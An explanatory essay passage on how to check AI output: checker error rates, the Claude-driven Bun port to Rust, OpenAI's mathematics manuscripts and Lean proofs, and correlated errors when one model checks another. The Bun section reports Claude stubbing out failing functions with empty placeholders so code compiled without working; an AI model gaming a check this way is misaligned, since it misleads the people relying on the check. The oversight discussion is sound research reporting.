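With $p$ = 5% and $f$ = 1%, the share of passing answers that are correct is $0.05/(0.05+0.0095) \approx 84\%$. With $p$ = 0.5% and the same checker, it falls to $0.005/(0.005+0.00995) \approx 33\%$, so two thirds of the answers that pass are wrong. A user would notice no change in the checker, and further attempts would not help, because they add wrong answers in the same proportion. Getting back to 84% would require a checker that passes only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

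More attempts can also raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If the model can't solve a problem, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers has a 45% chance of accepting at least one of 60 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{60}$). The checker therefore has to be stricter when the model's answers are less reliable.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, automatically rejects a large share of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 in parallel to translate the code into Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that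 three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The translation went through four kinds of checking:

- The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors after Claude had written the first full version.
- Bun's own tests contain more than a million individual checks. Because they are written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, they worked equally well for the old and the new version.
- Two separate copies of Claude reviewed each change. They received only the change itself, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
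- Sumner monitored the process, read much of the code, and confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped.

Each checker caught problems that another would have missed. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, so the code compiled without doing what it was supposed to do. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the tests would also have failed wherever they needed the missing functions. The reviewers also found bugs in code that compiled, including one that freed the same memory twice.

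Nineteen known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) still got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. Zig always ran that line, but the similar Rust command and everything inside it are removed from the version that users receive, so the file was missing from the list. One would expect this kind of error from a translator that relies on resemblance, although a tired engineer could easily make it too.

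Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old code. Part of the answer is that the Rust compiler now catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust suspends some of those protections, and neither the compiler nor the tests can show whether untested behaviour is correct. Kelley also calls the code unreviewed, while Sumner says that two copies of Claude reviewed every line. Their disagreement is partly about whether a model's review counts.

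Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude, so independent evidence matters. Prisma, which runs customers' software on Bun, repeated an earlier memory test with the Rust version. Memory use peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds, whereas the old version had passed 900 megabytes after about 96. Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that it was already in everyday use.

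The port is a nearly ideal case for checking because the old program defined what the new one should do. A developer who wants a feature that has never existed has to decide what it should do before anyone can write tests for it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has an even stricter checker in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 came with complete Lean proofs.

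OpenAI's much larger release on 6 October was more mixed. The 722 manuscripts came from a test of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

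OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the true error rate, because experts had read very few of the papers by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

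On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but an expert may need far longer to check one. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

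When proofs take little effort to produce, most of the work shifts to the people who check them. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Readers could then have largely relied on those results while experts worked through the rest.

Lean can't completely remove the need for experts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind contains a loop, but the Lean definition accidentally describes a kind of network that can't exist. Lean would accept a proof, because any claim about all members of an empty set is trivially true. Formal proofs can also be very long. The proof that settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and Epoch AI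 reports that its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

### A second model as the checker

When no program can check an answer and experts are scarce, developers often use another model to check it. This works well only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose a user accepts an answer only when two models agree, and each model is wrong on 10% of multiple-choice questions with four options. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right 81% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 0.3% of the time ($0.1 \times 0.1 / 3$), so about 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the second model's other errors fall on questions the first gets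 right, both are right 85% of the time, and 5.6% of accepted answers are wrong.

Real models do share errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for chance, using each model's error rate and how often other models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most possible.

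Tieman and Markou also measured how different the models were by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended questions. If two answers share many patterns, a compression program can store them in much less space together than separately. After the researchers removed the part of this measure that reflected only which characters the models used, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help identify pairs with fewer shared errors, since the scores for the most similar and most different pairs were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139).

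Even the most different models therefore failed together more often than chance would predict. The correction for chance probably understates the problem for a user, because it discounts wrong answers that most models choose, and a second model is least likely to catch those. Tieman and Markou did not test whether pairing very different models makes a system more reliable. Two 2025 studies they cite, *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* by Goel and colleagues and *Correlated errors in large language models* by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that models from different companies also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected.

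Proxies are a natural explanation, since developers train their models on much of the same public text and the models may learn the same misleading features from it. None of these results tests that explanation directly, and another possibility is that some questions have one wrong answer that would tempt anyone.

A second model can still be useful. In the Bun port, copies of the model that wrote the code reviewed it and found real bugs. Their task was to find faults in finished code rather than write it, and they did not see the reasoning that had led to those faults. The compiler and the tests then added evidence that didn't depend on any model's judgment.

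A model can also reject good work. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most prominent new results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". Neither the result nor that verdict had been confirmed when she wrote. Rejecting correct answers doesn't make the accepted ones less reliable, but when correct answers are rare, a system may discard the only one it finds.

### Work that a computer can check only in part

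In much professional work, a computer can check some parts but not others. In research, for example, running an experiment's code shows whether it works, but someone has to judge whether the experiment answers the question. A manager who looked only at whether the code ran could greatly overestimate the quality of the research.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4 and measured performance on both suitable and unsuitable tasks. On 18 tasks of a kind GPT-4 did well, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with access finished 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

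The researchers chose another task that looked no harder but was intended to be beyond GPT-4. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the figures meant. Access to GPT-4 made them worse at the task. About 84% reached the right conclusion without it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Current models might well be able to do this task, but the experiment is still evidence that people can fail to notice when a task is beyond what a model does reliably.

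Even on suitable tasks, a model may speed up only part of a job. Suppose writing code makes up 40% of the work on a software release and a model makes it three times as fast, while reviewing, testing and deciding what to build take as long as before. The team could then finish only about 36% more releases in the same time:

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/3} \approx 1.36$$

The gain would be smaller still if the model's code took longer to review than a colleague's.

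### When unpredictable failure cancels the gain

A sceptic can argue that a tool which fails unpredictably saves nothing, because its user has to check everything. Whether this is true depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, the model gets it right with probability $p$, and a reliable check takes $c$ minutes. If the user does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the average time is $c + (1-p)T$. Ignoring the time spent waiting for the model, this is less than $T$ only if

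$$c < pT$$

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and a model gets it right 80% of the time. If checking the model's answer takes ten minutes, and the person does the task themselves whenever the answer is wrong, the average time falls to 22 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, which is slower than not using the model.

Suppose a narrow tool can do only 30% of the tasks but never fails on them, and the user can tell in advance which ones they are. It needs no checking and saves an average of 18 minutes per task, while the broader model saves 38 minutes with the quick check and loses two with the slow one. Dependability is therefore most valuable where checking is slow. If users could also predict the broader model's failures, they could skip the check and save 48 minutes per task, so unpredictability reduces the time saved even when checking is easy.

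Undetected errors can cancel out the time a model saves. If the ten-minute check misses one error in ten, one task in fifty will still contain a mistake. If each of these mistakes takes 40 hours to fix, they add an average of 48 minutes per task, which is more than the model saves. The same model could therefore be worth using for drafts but not for drug doses. People's expectations add to this risk, since Vafa and colleagues found that users can be more likely to trust a more capable model with questions it gets wrong.

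A developer can also use an unreliable model to make a reliable tool. The function that FunSearch found for the card problem gives the same 512 cards every time it runs, and anyone can check that they contain no set. The language model's failures made the search take longer but did not affect the quality of the result.

A model is less likely to be right on tasks far from its training data, so checking its answers has to be quicker to be worthwhile. If the model succeeds 5% of the time on a task that would take a person an hour, each check has to take less than three minutes to save time. Good tests can easily check a program in an obscure programming language within that limit, but an expert can almost never check an unfamiliar proof that quickly.
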